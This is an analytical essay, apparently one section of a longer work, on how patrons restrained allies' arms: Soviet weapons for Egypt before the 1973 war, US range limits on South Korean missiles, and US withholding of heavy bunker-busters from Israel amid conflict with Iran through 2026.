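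Washington did not respond as Sadat had hoped, so he turned back to Moscow. In October 1972 Egypt let three Soviet warships moor at Port Said and sent its prime minister to repair relations. The following spring Egypt's new war minister, Ahmad Ismail Ali, persuaded the Soviets to resume sending offensive weapons. According to Gawrych, Soviet aid in 1973 was greater than before the expulsion. Moscow's leverage had always been weaker than its monopoly on supply suggested, because its Mediterranean fleet needed Egyptian ports. Sadat had now also shown he was willing to send Soviet forces away.

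The new weapons included Scuds, ballistic missiles with a range of about 290 kilometres. Kuzmin and Abdalla say that Soviet leaders suggested them to deter Israel from bombing the Egyptian interior again, by threatening Israeli cities in return. They date the first deliveries to about April 1973, while Gawrych puts them in mid-September. According to an American magazine report relayed in JTA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt Poised to Strike Israeli Cities*, the missiles left a Black Sea port on 12 September. The date matters because Kuzmin and Abdalla believe the missiles helped Sadat make his final decision to attack. If the missiles arrived in September, he had committed himself to war long before he had them.

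### A crossing without the bombers

In January 1972 Sadat met his senior commanders at his house in Giza. Most wanted a general war to recover Sinai but thought the army wasn't ready for one. General Muhammad Sadiq, the war minister, argued that a smaller attack would gain nothing. Egyptian studies predicted 17,000 casualties crossing the canal, and Soviet estimates were as high as 35,000 in the first four days. Sadiq wanted 250,000 better trained and equipped troops first, and stressed that the air force could not challenge Israel's.

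New aircraft alone would not have solved that problem. Gawrych notes that Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year and Egyptian pilots 70. Sadat reckoned that the army would need five to ten years to prepare, and that neither the economy nor public patience would last that long. After a stormy meeting on 24 October 1972, he dismissed Sadiq and had the army prepare for a war it could fight with what it had.

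| What Egypt lacked | What the plan used instead |
|---|---|
| **Fighters able to defeat Israel's** | Anti-aircraft missiles near the canal, covering a strip roughly 10 kilometres deep on the far side |
| **Tank crews able to match Israel's in open desert** | Infantry with anti-tank missiles, dug in to meet the counter-attacks |
| **Bombers to deter raids on Egyptian cities** | Air defences around the cities and, later, the Scuds |
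| **The strength to beat Israel alone** | A simultaneous Syrian attack in the north |

In his directive of 1 October 1973, Sadat told his commanders to inflict the heaviest losses they could and so break Israel's confidence that its strength alone would deter an attack. The plan did not require Egypt to destroy the Israeli army. Sadat expected the shock to bring the United States into serious negotiations.

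The Egyptian idea of a limited war was older than the quarrel over bombers. Nasser's confidant Muhammad Heikal had described such a battle in a newspaper article in 1969. Sadat told Tito that he had meant to cross the canal by the end of 1971 and dig in about 50 kilometres beyond it. The shortage of aircraft did, however, rule out the larger war that most Egyptian generals preferred, and kept the first advance close to the missile batteries.

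Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt lacked long-range weapons. The country's leaders believed that Egypt would not consider war until it could strike Israel's interior, according to a scholar named Israeli, writing in *Middle East Policy*. They were right about what Egypt needed for a general war but wrongly assumed that it would not fight a limited one. The Soviet limit thus helped Egypt achieve surprise.

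Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. According to Jennings's *Crossing under Fire*, more than 100,000 Egyptian troops and 1,000 tanks crossed the canal, and Soviet-made missiles devastated the hasty Israeli counter-attacks. The missiles included the portable anti-aircraft and anti-tank types that Moscow had begun offering in 1968, while steering Nasser away from bombers. On 14 October Egyptian armour advanced beyond the missile cover, partly to relieve pressure on Syria, and lost more than 200 tanks. The next night Israeli troops began crossing the canal in the other direction.

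### Restraint or slow delivery?

Gamasy remembered that Soviet policy was to refuse war and withhold weapons. Kuzmin and Abdalla give a milder account, in which Moscow did not object to an Egyptian attack in principle but feared that arms without a sound plan would start one too early. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, who have used many Soviet veterans' memoirs, reject altogether the claim that Moscow held back. The Washington Institute's *Book Review* contrasts their 2017 book, *The Soviet-Israeli War*, with the conventional view that détente restrained Moscow. The Israeli diplomat David Kimche had gone further, calling the crisis of 1972 a Soviet ruse to hide large arms shipments.

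Ginor and Remez point out on History News Network that the Soviets evacuated advisers' families from Egypt just before the October attack, which is hard to explain if the advisers had left 15 months earlier. *Soviet Advisers in Egypt before, during, and after Their “Expulsion” (1972)* (2023) presents the memoir of a Soviet radio specialist who stayed on until 1973. In *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter of their book, Ginor and Remez add that Soviet operators came with the Scuds and that Soviet officers joined the final war councils.

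This is good evidence that the expulsion was partial and that Moscow helped Egypt prepare in 1973, but weaker evidence about 1971 and early 1972. Sadat's complaint to Tito was private, and his letter of April 1972 went to Brezhnev, whom he had no need to deceive about Soviet deliveries. Kissinger thought the letter read like "the plea of a worried client to his patron".

Some of the delay was probably ordinary slowness. Sadat blamed the three-man Soviet leadership for slow decisions. He may also have exaggerated how late the aircraft were. He told Tito that everything had been due by the end of 1971, but according to the American summary of the October talks, aircraft deliveries were to continue into 1972. Still, if Sadat reported Brezhnev's admission accurately, Moscow deliberately withheld weapons for at least the months before the summit. It largely stopped withholding them over the following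 year.

### What the limit achieved

The delays may have helped postpone the war. In February 1972 Sadat agreed to take no military action before the summit, which gave Brezhnev the quiet he wanted. When war came, Egypt made no serious attempt to bomb Israel's cities. It fired a few Scuds at Israeli forces near the canal just before the first ceasefire. The war still produced the kind of crisis Moscow had feared. On 24 October Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on a worldwide alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the alert to a mistaken American report that the Scuds carried nuclear warheads.

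Moscow withheld the weapons Egypt needed to reconquer Sinai, but this limit failed to prevent the war because Sadat chose one that required far less. The weapons an ally needs before it will attack depend on what it hopes to gain, and Sadat needed only to take a strip of desert and get the world's attention. He also risked less by attacking because, according to Kuzmin and Abdalla, the Soviets had promised to help obtain a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations if the fighting went badly.

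Anti-aircraft missiles protected Cairo in 1970 and an invading army in 1973, as Jervis's classification of weapons would suggest. Moscow could not have withheld them without leaving Egypt open to Israeli bombing. Modern pontoon bridges would have been better to withhold, because Egypt did not need them to defend its own bank of the canal but could not move an army's tanks across quickly without them. Sadat had complained to Tito that his old bridges took two hours to build, but the Soviets had already agreed in October 1971 to supply bridging equipment.

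After the war Sadat steadily moved Egypt closer to the United States, and in 1976 he ended Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. In 1979 Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel that returned Sinai, and the United States agreed to sell Egypt Phantoms, the aircraft Sadat had spent years asking the Soviet Union to help him match.

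## South Korea's missile range limits, 1979 to 2021

Unlike the Soviet limit on Egypt, the American limit on South Korean missiles consisted of two numbers. From 1979, South Korea could build ballistic missiles with a range of up to 180 kilometres and a warhead of up to 500 kilograms. (A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight and then coasts to its target.) The two governments later raised the range limit to 300 kilometres and then to 800, dropped the weight limit, and ended all restrictions in May 2021.

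### Park's bomb

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961, began to doubt American protection in 1970, when President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. In December 1971 Park started a ballistic missile programme and asked for a range of 200 kilometres by 1975 (International Crisis Group, *The New South Korean Missile Guidelines and Future Prospects for Regional Stability*, 2012). Three years later he authorised work on a nuclear warhead. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a declassified CIA study of this secret effort, called Project 890. About fifty people worked on the warhead, squabbling often and making little progress, and more than 250 worked on the missile. The CIA saw no sign that anyone had considered who would control the finished weapons. American officials came to regard Park as an unpredictable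 client who needed restraint.

To get plutonium for a bomb, South Korea, like Taiwan, turned to reprocessing used reactor fuel. It planned to buy a French plant, which it said was for research. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, describes an October 1975 meeting at which the Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. American diplomats replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating". Korean officials also resented that Japan was buying a much larger French plant. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, answered that Japan did not border North Korea.

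Washington had leverage beyond its troop presence. Congress was ready to block loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations, and the United States had a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactors it supplied. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also applied pressure. A French official said France would accept cancellation if the French company was compensated. Park dropped the French deal in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

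Two of Kissinger's staff had been less confident, warning him in 1975 that Park's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain even if Washington stopped the plant. In January 1977 President Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea. By September Park's engineers were working on the missile again.

### The bargain of 1979

The missile, called Baekgom, or white bear, was a reworked Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that South Korea already had. Its designers needed foreign help, especially with solid fuel. *Early Indicators* (Hayes, 1999) recounts how Lockheed tried for more than a year and a half to get American approval to sell South Korea a fuel factory and train its staff. Lockheed gave up and sold the equipment to a trading company in California, which obtained an export licence and shipped it to South Korea. South Korea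 bought the manufacturing method in France. Refusing parts could slow the programme but was unlikely to stop it, so Washington had a reason to trade parts for a limit.

Sources disagree about when South Korea first accepted a range limit of 180 kilometres. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Korea Missile Overview* gives 1972, while Hayes and Moon place it during the quarrel over fuel technology in 1975 and 1976. The later date is more plausible, because South Korean engineers did not choose the Nike Hercules as their model until 1974.

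Baekgom flew successfully in September 1978. Kim reports in *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* that the United States then sent a letter demanding a halt, and that Defence Minister No Jae-hyun replied by promising to keep missiles within a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. In return, South Korea could buy American materials, components and technology for missiles within those limits.

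An atomic bomb would have fit within the missile's weight limit. The CIA expected a first South Korean nuclear warhead to weigh at most 450 kilograms. South Korea lacked one because it had no plutonium. The range limit mainly determined how much of North Korea the South could strike, and from where.

Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979, the month of the agreement. General Chun Doo-hwan, who then seized power and badly wanted American recognition, cancelled Baekgom and dismissed more than thirty managers at the weapons agency. He changed his mind after North Korean agents tried to kill him with a bomb in Rangoon in 1983. Yang's *The Monster Missiles Emerging This Year... Development History* traces the Hyunmoo-1 to that attack. The missile had the same range and warhead weight as Baekgom and entered service in 1987.

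### What each range could reach

The table gives approximate straight-line distances to each target from the nearest part of the front and from Busan, on the south-east coast. The last two columns show the first range limit that covered each target.

| Target | From the front | From Busan | Limit needed at the front | Limit needed in Busan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pyongyang** | 150 km | 520 km | 180 km | 800 km |
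| **Yongbyon nuclear complex** | 230 km | 590 km | 300 km | 800 km |
| **Sinuiju, on the Chinese border** | 320 km | 690 km | 800 km | 800 km |
| **Northern tip of North Korea** | 520 km | 870 km | 800 km | Beyond every limit |

A missile with a 180-kilometre range had to be launched from within about 30 kilometres of the border to hit Pyongyang. The 300-kilometre limit allowed launches from farther back, but many North Korean missile bases were still out of range. Klingner (2012), in *U.S. Should Allow South Korea to Extend Its Missile Range*, objected that South Korea could hit targets in the North's rear only from launchers along the border, where enemy artillery could destroy them.

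A range of 800 kilometres removed most of that problem. The International Crisis Group's *South Korean Ballistic Missile Ranges* (2011) calculated that such missiles could strike anywhere in the North even if the launchers had retreated to the "Pusan perimeter", the corner of the country that American and South Korean troops held in the summer of 1950. The calculation is correct for launchers at the perimeter's northern edge, but not for launchers in Busan itself.

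The longer ranges also covered parts of other countries. Fukuoka in Japan, about 210 kilometres from Busan, was already within the 300-kilometre limit. The 800-kilometre limit added Osaka and Shanghai, the latter about 610 kilometres from South Korea's south-west coast. Beijing and Tokyo, each at least 900 kilometres from the South Korean mainland, remained out of range.

A range limit means little without a weight limit, because the same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. A rough formula, which ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, shows how much farther:

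speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

range = speed² ÷ g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. As an example, an invented missile has 3,320 kilograms of fuel, a casing and engine of 1,000 kilograms, and an exhaust speed of 2,400 metres per second.

| Warhead | Range |
|---|---|
| 250 kg | 990 km |
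| 500 kg | 800 km |
| 1,000 kg | 560 km |
| 2,000 kg | 330 km |

The 2012 rules allowed a similar trade-off between range and warhead weight. South Korea could have missiles that carried 500 kilograms for 800 kilometres, or 1,000 kilograms for 550 kilometres. Doubling the warhead's weight does not halve the range, because the missile also has to lift its own casing.

### Checking a secret agreement

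The text of the guidelines is still secret. According to the International Crisis Group, they also covered the number of missiles and launchers and how South Korea should use them. American inspectors examined the Hyunmoo-1 in 1990 and found that it complied. South Korea's purchases of American parts probably gave Washington a second source of information.

Test flights were harder to interpret. In April 1999 South Korea fired a missile that landed only 40 kilometres away, but American analysts believed it could fly far beyond 180. Engineers can cut a test short, so outsiders have to estimate a missile's full range from its size and motor. That autumn the press reported that South Korea was developing forbidden missiles. *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (Wagner, 2001) reports that both governments strongly denied it. Neither has published details of the April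 test, so it remains unclear whether South Korea broke the agreement.

### Four revisions

| Announced | Change | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| **17 January 2001** | 300 km with 500 kg | North Korea tested the Nodong, with a range of 1,000 km, and in 1998 launched a longer-range rocket |
| **7 October 2012** | 800 km with 500 kg, or less range with more weight | North Korea made two attacks in 2010 and attempted a satellite launch in April 2012 |
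| **7 November 2017** | No weight limit | North Korea held its sixth nuclear test that September |
| **28 July 2020** | Solid fuel allowed in space rockets | South Korea's space agency had asked repeatedly |

The first revision was made in 2001, although some sources, including Defense News, date it to 1997. The U.S. State Department's *S. Korea's New Missile Guidelines Balance Security, Non-Proliferation*, issued on 17 January 2001, refers to South Korea's announcement "earlier today". In 1997 the two governments were still negotiating.

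Those negotiations took more than five years and twenty rounds. The Americans wanted to inspect missile factories, receive information before each stage of a project, see South Korea's civilian rocket research, and forbid research on missiles that could fly beyond 300 kilometres. But the final guidelines allowed research on longer-range missiles, as well as civilian rockets of any range.

Fear of entrapment may have prolonged the talks. Kim Ji-il argues that the hard line President Kim Young-sam (1993–1998) took towards the North made Washington afraid that longer-range South Korean missiles would draw it into a war (summarised in Noh, Cha and Hong, 2023, *한미 미사일지침 개정과 한국의 국방력 발전 방향*, a Korean-language study for the Asan Institute). The next president, Kim Dae-jung, favoured reconciliation, but President Clinton still refused his request for a 500-kilometre range in 1999. Washington was then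 seeking a missile deal with the North, and approving longer-range missiles for the South would have made one harder to get.

The 300-kilometre figure came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement begun in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Members may generally build such missiles, but since 1993 the United States had required new members without nuclear weapons to give up missiles of this class, and admission needed every member's consent. South Korea wanted to join because membership promised access to foreign space technology. It became the 33rd member on 26 March 2001 (*South Korea Joins MTCR*, Arms Control Today, 2001), but the US Commerce Department continued to refuse it rocket exports.

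South Korea had already found another supplier in Russia. It had lent the Soviet Union money in 1991, and Russia, short of cash, repaid part of the debt in weapons and technical help. A South Korean businessman also said he had won a contract to scrap Russian intercontinental missiles and had shipped engines and other parts home, where the intelligence service stored them. The Hyunmoo-2, the ballistic missile South Korea built next, looks much like the Russian Iskander. The International Crisis Group found no conclusive proof of copying but thought copying would explain how South Korea put missiles into service after so few test flights.

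### The attacks of 2010

In March 2010 a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, sank, killing 46 sailors, and investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. In November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing four people. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionate and that American officials worked to calm the South Korean government.

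President Lee Myung-bak pressed for a limit of 800 kilometres. He argued that the old limit was based on a war fought around the border, while North Korea could now hit all of South Korea. In April 2012 an unnamed officer revealed a plan to answer an attack on Seoul with an attack on Pyongyang. The United States therefore had reason to fear that longer-range missiles would help South Korea turn a border clash into a war, but it had less power to refuse them. In 2011 the International Crisis Group judged any extension "very unlikely". A year later it reported that South Korea had been prepared to abandon all the restrictions and that Washington could not have stopped it.

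The longer range was probably a poor response to the attacks that prompted it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that such missiles were unlikely to deter a torpedo attack or a brief artillery barrage, and were poor weapons against mobile launchers. They were more useful against bases and nuclear sites in a full-scale war. The change also weakened the MTCR's rule for new members. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist quoted in Arms Control Today's *South Korea Extends Missile Range*, called the damage "troublesome" but warned against overestimating it.

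### What the range limit left out

By then South Korea could already strike all of the North with cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft and did not fall under the same range limit. It had begun concentrating on them in the 1990s. The Hyunmoo-3B, with a range of 1,000 kilometres, reportedly entered service in 2009, and engineers were developing a 1,500-kilometre version.

Cruise missiles were accurate to within about three metres, but they were slow, and the North might shoot them down or jam their satellite navigation. A ballistic missile fired from a hidden mobile launcher would arrive in three to five minutes. The guidelines therefore limited South Korea's ability to strike suddenly more than they limited its reach. This had some value, because an enemy with its own missiles has most reason to pre-empt a surprise attack.

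### From 2017 to the end

The 2017 revision took only about six months to negotiate. Noh and colleagues cite Kim Ji-il's explanation that North Korea's missiles by then also threatened the United States, so Washington cared more about strengthening South Korea than about the risk of an arms race.

The 800-kilometre limit formally remained, but removing the weight limit undermined it. The Hyunmoo-4, which South Korea tested in 2020, can carry 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometres and is meant to destroy underground command posts. If its casing and engine weigh as much as that warhead, the formula above gives a range of roughly 1,300 kilometres with 500 kilograms, enough to reach Beijing or Tokyo. Only South Korea's promise and its choice of warhead now kept the missile within the 800-kilometre limit.

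The 2020 revision concerned space rockets. The 2001 guidelines had allowed civilian rockets only small solid-fuel motors, because solid fuel can stay loaded for years and be fired at once, which makes it ideal for missiles. Officials in Seoul said the 800-kilometre limit would stay "for now", according to Asia Economy's *Missile Range Limit of 800km Maintained*. Ten months later, on 21 May 2021, President Moon Jae-in announced at the White House that the guidelines were over, and Chung Sye-kyun, his prime minister until that April, celebrated "complete missile sovereignty", according to *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021).

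China responded mildly, and its foreign ministry spokesman complained less about the end of the limits than about the summit statement's references to Taiwan and the South China Sea. Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* suggests that China saw little new danger, since Shanghai was already within range, and worried more about a closer alliance between South Korea and the United States. North Korea's state news agency published one article, by a commentator without an official title, accusing the United States of double-dealing. The North had protested more loudly in 2017, when a change to the guidelines allowed warheads heavy enough to threaten its bunkers.

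South Korea has since concentrated on heavier warheads and new launch platforms. In September 2021 it fired a ballistic missile from a submerged submarine. In October 2024 it paraded the Hyunmoo-5, whose warhead weighs about eight tonnes, and a year later the defence minister said units would start receiving it by the end of 2025. Some outside estimates give the missile a range of more than 3,000 kilometres with a light warhead, but South Korea has published no figure. The country also put a satellite into orbit with a solid-fuel rocket in December 2023.

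### A slow failure or a long success?

The guidelines can look like a cap that gradually failed. Every revision loosened them, and the intervals between changes shrank from 21 years to almost 12, then five, then under three, then ten months. South Korea bought Russian technology and built cruise missiles while the guidelines were in force. In 2012 it won a range limit of 800 kilometres, partly because it was ready to walk out.

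South Korea limited the range of its missiles for 42 years, and there is no proof that it ever deployed one that broke the rules. For most of that time it could comply safely, as long as it trusted the United States to send aircraft against the targets its own missiles could not reach. That trust weakened after 2010, and North Korea's growing arsenal raised the minimum South Korea needed to defend itself. If the limit had stayed at 180 kilometres, it would probably have collapsed in the 1990s, when South Korea had both a reason to exceed it and a supplier willing to help.

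On balance, the cap seems to have lasted because it was revised, at least until 2017. West Germany's limits had loosened in much the same way, but there NATO's commander recommended the changes. South Korea had to persuade a reluctant United States, and each delay gave it more time to find substitutes. After 2017 the remaining range limit restrained little, and the United States gave it up because it wanted a stronger ally against North Korea and, some observers believe, against China.

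It is harder to show that the guidelines prevented a war. South Korea never attacked the North, but the presence of American troops and an American general's wartime command of South Korean forces also discouraged an attack. The separate restraint on nuclear weapons has lasted longer than the missile limits. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and still has no bomb, although polls regularly find that most South Koreans want one. That restraint may now be loosening too. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and backed a process meant to lead to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the technology it had forced Park to give up.

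## Israel and Iran: the bombs the United States kept for itself

The United States sells Israel fighters that can reach Iran and bombs that can break through several metres of concrete. It has never sold Israel, or any other ally, its largest non-nuclear bomb or the stealth bomber that drops it. Together, the bomb and bomber offered the best chance of wrecking Iran's most deeply buried nuclear site from the air without nuclear weapons. Successive presidents kept this limit without signing any agreement with Israel like the South Korean missile guidelines.

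Iran enriches uranium at buried sites. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful. Israeli governments saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a threat to their country's existence. American presidents also wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, but for most of this period they preferred sanctions, sabotage and negotiation to a war in which Iran could hit American troops across the region.

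### Ninety metres of rock

The Fordow enrichment plant lies inside a mountain near Qom, under nearly 90 metres of rock, according to Michigan Public (2025). Israel's heaviest known bunker-buster, the American-made GBU-28, weighs a little over two tonnes and can go through about six metres of reinforced concrete.

The American GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, weighs nearly 14 tonnes. According to Scientific American, it can reportedly penetrate about 60 metres of rock or concrete as strong as a bridge deck. Harder material would stop it sooner, and a military analyst quoted by DW said Iran had developed an especially hard concrete to protect its plant at Fordow. Even at 60 metres, a single bomb would stop about 30 metres short of the plant, so an attacker would have to drop several into the same hole or find an existing shaft.

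Israel would also need a different aircraft, because an F-15 fighter can carry only about 10 tonnes of weapons in total and cannot lift the bomb. The US Air Force drops it from the B-2, a stealth bomber that also carries nuclear weapons. The United States has 19 B-2s and has never transferred one to an ally, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan ‘Bunker Buster Act’ would arm Israel with B-2 bombers*. Transferring even two would remove a tenth of the fleet, so the United States had a good reason to refuse that was unrelated to restraining Israel.

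Israel had other ways to attack Fordow, but they were all worse than using the American bomb. *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists repeated Israeli air strikes, sabotage and nuclear weapons, along with the American bomb and diplomacy. Israeli jets could collapse the entrances, but Iran could dig them out. Israeli commandos blew up an underground missile factory in Syria in September 2024, but Fordow is much farther from Israel.

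### What Israel asked for and what it got

In early 2008 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert's government asked President George W. Bush for bunker-busting bombs, equipment to refuel aircraft on the way to Iran, and permission to fly over Iraq, whose airspace American forces then controlled. The intended target was Natanz, the only Iranian enrichment plant then known. The White House put off the first two requests and refused the third, according to Dawn.

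Bush refused to help Israel attack but offered other help and strengthened its defences. *U.S. Rejected Aid for Israeli Raid on Iranian Nuclear Site* (Sanger, 2009) reported that Bush told the Israelis about a new covert effort to sabotage Iran's programme. The Guardian (2008) reported that Washington also demanded warning of any attack and offered to improve Israel's missile defences. Israel rejected these terms and reserved the right to act. That autumn, an American crew still set up a powerful radar in the Negev desert to give Israel earlier warning of Iranian missiles.

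These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. According to Reuters (2009), the White House was unsure what it had prevented, because it could not tell whether Olmert had decided to strike or was pressing for U.S. action before Bush left office.

The limit on smaller bombs did not last. The Media Line's *U.S. Rejects Israel’s Request to Buy ‘Bunker-Busters’* reports that the United States supplied GBU-28s in 2005 and 2006 but refused more in 2008. The Obama administration released another 55 in 2009. According to a leaked American cable from that November, the two governments wanted to handle a delivery quietly so that nobody would accuse Washington of helping to prepare a strike on Iran.

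By then Israel also had to worry about a deeper target, Fordow, whose existence President Obama revealed in September 2009. That year an American officer saw intelligence photographs of construction in the mountains, then studied the site with a colleague for 15 years, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*. They realised that the United States had no adequate weapon either, Deseret News (2025) reports. The U.S. Air Force received its first GBU-57s in 2011, so until then the United States had no such bomb to withhold.

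Some members of Congress wanted to give Israel the big bunker-buster bomb. Josh Gottheimer was the main sponsor of a first bill, reported by The Algemeiner (2020), and introduced others in 2022, 2024 and 2025. According to Jewish Insider, the aim was to let Israel act independently against Iran's most fortified sites. The U.S. Congress' *Bunker Buster Act of 2025* (2025) had five sponsors from both parties. According to PolicySoup's *Bunker Buster Act of 2025*, the bill would let the president, after certain certifications, lengthen Israeli runways, build storage for the bombs, and supply suitable aircraft or base them in Israel. The bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and stayed there.

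Israel's shortage of tanker aircraft, which refuel fighters in flight, is less clearly a cap. Most of Iran is at least 1,500 kilometres from Israel, and by 2021 Israel had only seven old tankers. In *To Offset Dangerous Iran Deal, Expedite KC-46As to Israel*, a paper for a pro-Israel advocacy group, Cicurel (2022) argued that this shortage made an Israeli threat to strike less credible. Washington approved the sale of eight new KC-46 tankers in 2020 but declined in December 2021 to speed up delivery.

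The War Zone's *Israel’s Request To Speed Delivery Of KC-46 Tankers* attributes that refusal to a backlog at Boeing, whose tankers had technical faults and were also reaching the US Air Force late. Israel's own slow purchasing also let Japan and Italy move ahead of it in the queue, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Boeing's problems are enough to explain the delay, though American officials may have welcomed it while they negotiated with Iran.

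### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth time. Its aircraft hit Natanz, air defences and missile launchers, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Fordow survived, and Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yechiel Leiter, told Fox News that the operation had to be completed "with the elimination of Fordo".

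On 22 June seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s on Fordow and Natanz, in an operation involving more than 125 American aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. Twelve of the bombs fell on two ventilation shafts at Fordow that Iran had capped with concrete, Good Morning America (2025) reported from a Pentagon briefing. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first bomb at each shaft was meant to remove the cap so that the others could fall into the plant.

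The extent of the damage is disputed. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the bombs had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months, according to CBS News, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years (TRT World's *Bunker Buster Act*). Inspectors could not verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium had gone, so the American bombs may have closed Fordow without ending the programme.

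A ceasefire took effect on 24 June, but Israel sent jets that morning to retaliate for an Iranian missile fired after the deadline. While they were on their way, President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. Israel hit one minor target and called off the other strikes.

Washington knew of the Israeli attack beforehand, but whether it consented is harder to establish. In April, American officials said Trump had declined to back an Israeli plan for a strike in May that relied on American help. On the night of the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it unilateral and said the United States was not involved. The next day Trump said he had known everything in advance, and in November 2025 he claimed to have been very much in charge of it. Both men had an interest in how the attack was described, since Rubio had to protect American troops from retaliation and Trump could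 take credit for a success. Their statements leave open whether Trump approved the attack, merely declined to stop it, or was told too late to stop it.

### Who began each round in 2026

| Date | How it began | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| **28 February** | The United States and Israel attacked together | Trump had ordered the American operation the day before |
| **Early June** | Israel bombed Beirut, Iran fired at Israel, and Israel struck Iran | It reportedly knew of the Beirut raid and stopped a wider attack on Iran |
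| **10–11 June** | American strikes as talks stalled | Its own operation |
| **Late June** | American strikes after an attack on a merchant ship | Its own operation |
| **Early August** | American strikes over several nights | Its own operation, without Israel |
| **Start of September** | American strikes, then Iranian retaliation | Its own operation |
| **Late November** | No attack | It reportedly discouraged an Israeli strike |

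The February war opened with an Israeli air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said American intelligence had guided it. On 2 March Rubio told reporters, "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action" (Axios, *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split*, 2026). He said the United States struck first to reduce its casualties, because Iran would have responded to Israel by attacking American forces. He called that expected attack an imminent threat (ABC News, *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026).

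Critics took this as an admission that Israel had pulled the United States into the war (JTA's *Did Israel force Trump into war with Iran?* (2026)). Rubio rejected that reading and accused reporters of taking his words out of context, according to MEAWW's *Rubio disputes reporter’s interpretation of his Iran and Israel comments*. The joint opening shows that the United States consented to the February operation, but not whether Trump would have gone to war then if he had not expected Israel to attack.

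In April the three governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Netanyahu's office said the ceasefire did not cover Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group in Lebanon, but Pakistan, the mediator, said it did (WSB-TV's *The Latest*). The disagreement mattered in June, when an Israeli raid on Beirut led Israel and Iran to exchange fire for the first time since the ceasefire (AP 2026).

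Eichner (2026), in *Behind Israel’s halted Iran strike*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Unnamed sources told him that Trump had authorised the Beirut raid if Hezbollah hit Israeli communities, and that the Israeli army gave American commanders its target list. Israel then prepared to send dozens of jets against targets across Iran. Trump called Netanyahu and warned that Israel would be on its own if it launched a broad attack, but he accepted a limited response. Netanyahu stopped the rest.

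The United States carried out the next strikes, and Iran responded by firing at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran*, 2026). An agreement that month reopened the Strait of Hormuz and restricted Israeli operations in Lebanon, and Israeli officials expected it to limit their freedom to strike Iran too (The Jerusalem Post's *Did Iran, Donald Trump, or Israel come out ahead?*). According to D'Urso's *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (2026), more American strikes and another halt followed within weeks.

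The ceasefire broke down in July. In August, Israel learned from one of Trump's posts that he had cancelled a major attack, according to *Everything depends on Trump* (Crissy, 2026). AP's *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026) describes another exchange of fire at the start of September.

In late November, Netanyahu reportedly asked for American permission to strike again. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected* cites a regional diplomat who said Netanyahu offered to attack alone but wanted American help against any Iranian counterattack. Officials in Washington resisted, and he backed off. His office called the report false. Trump confirmed only that he had not approved a strike and that he opposed one before Israel formed a new government.

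While Trump was restraining Israel, the United States was making it easier for Israel to attack alone. The first KC-46 tanker arrived on 27 May, less than two weeks before Trump's telephone call. In September the administration sought approval for a $2.8 billion bomb sale that included 20,000 penetrator warheads, according to Ynet's *US prepares $2.8 billion bomb sale to Israel* (2026).

### Did the missing bombs delay an attack?

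The best evidence that these limits restrained Israel comes from 2008, when it gave up the idea of a strike for the time being after estimating that it could not damage the Iranian programme significantly, according to Ynet's *US refused to help Israel attack Iran*. A government that expects a strike to achieve little has less reason to risk retaliation.

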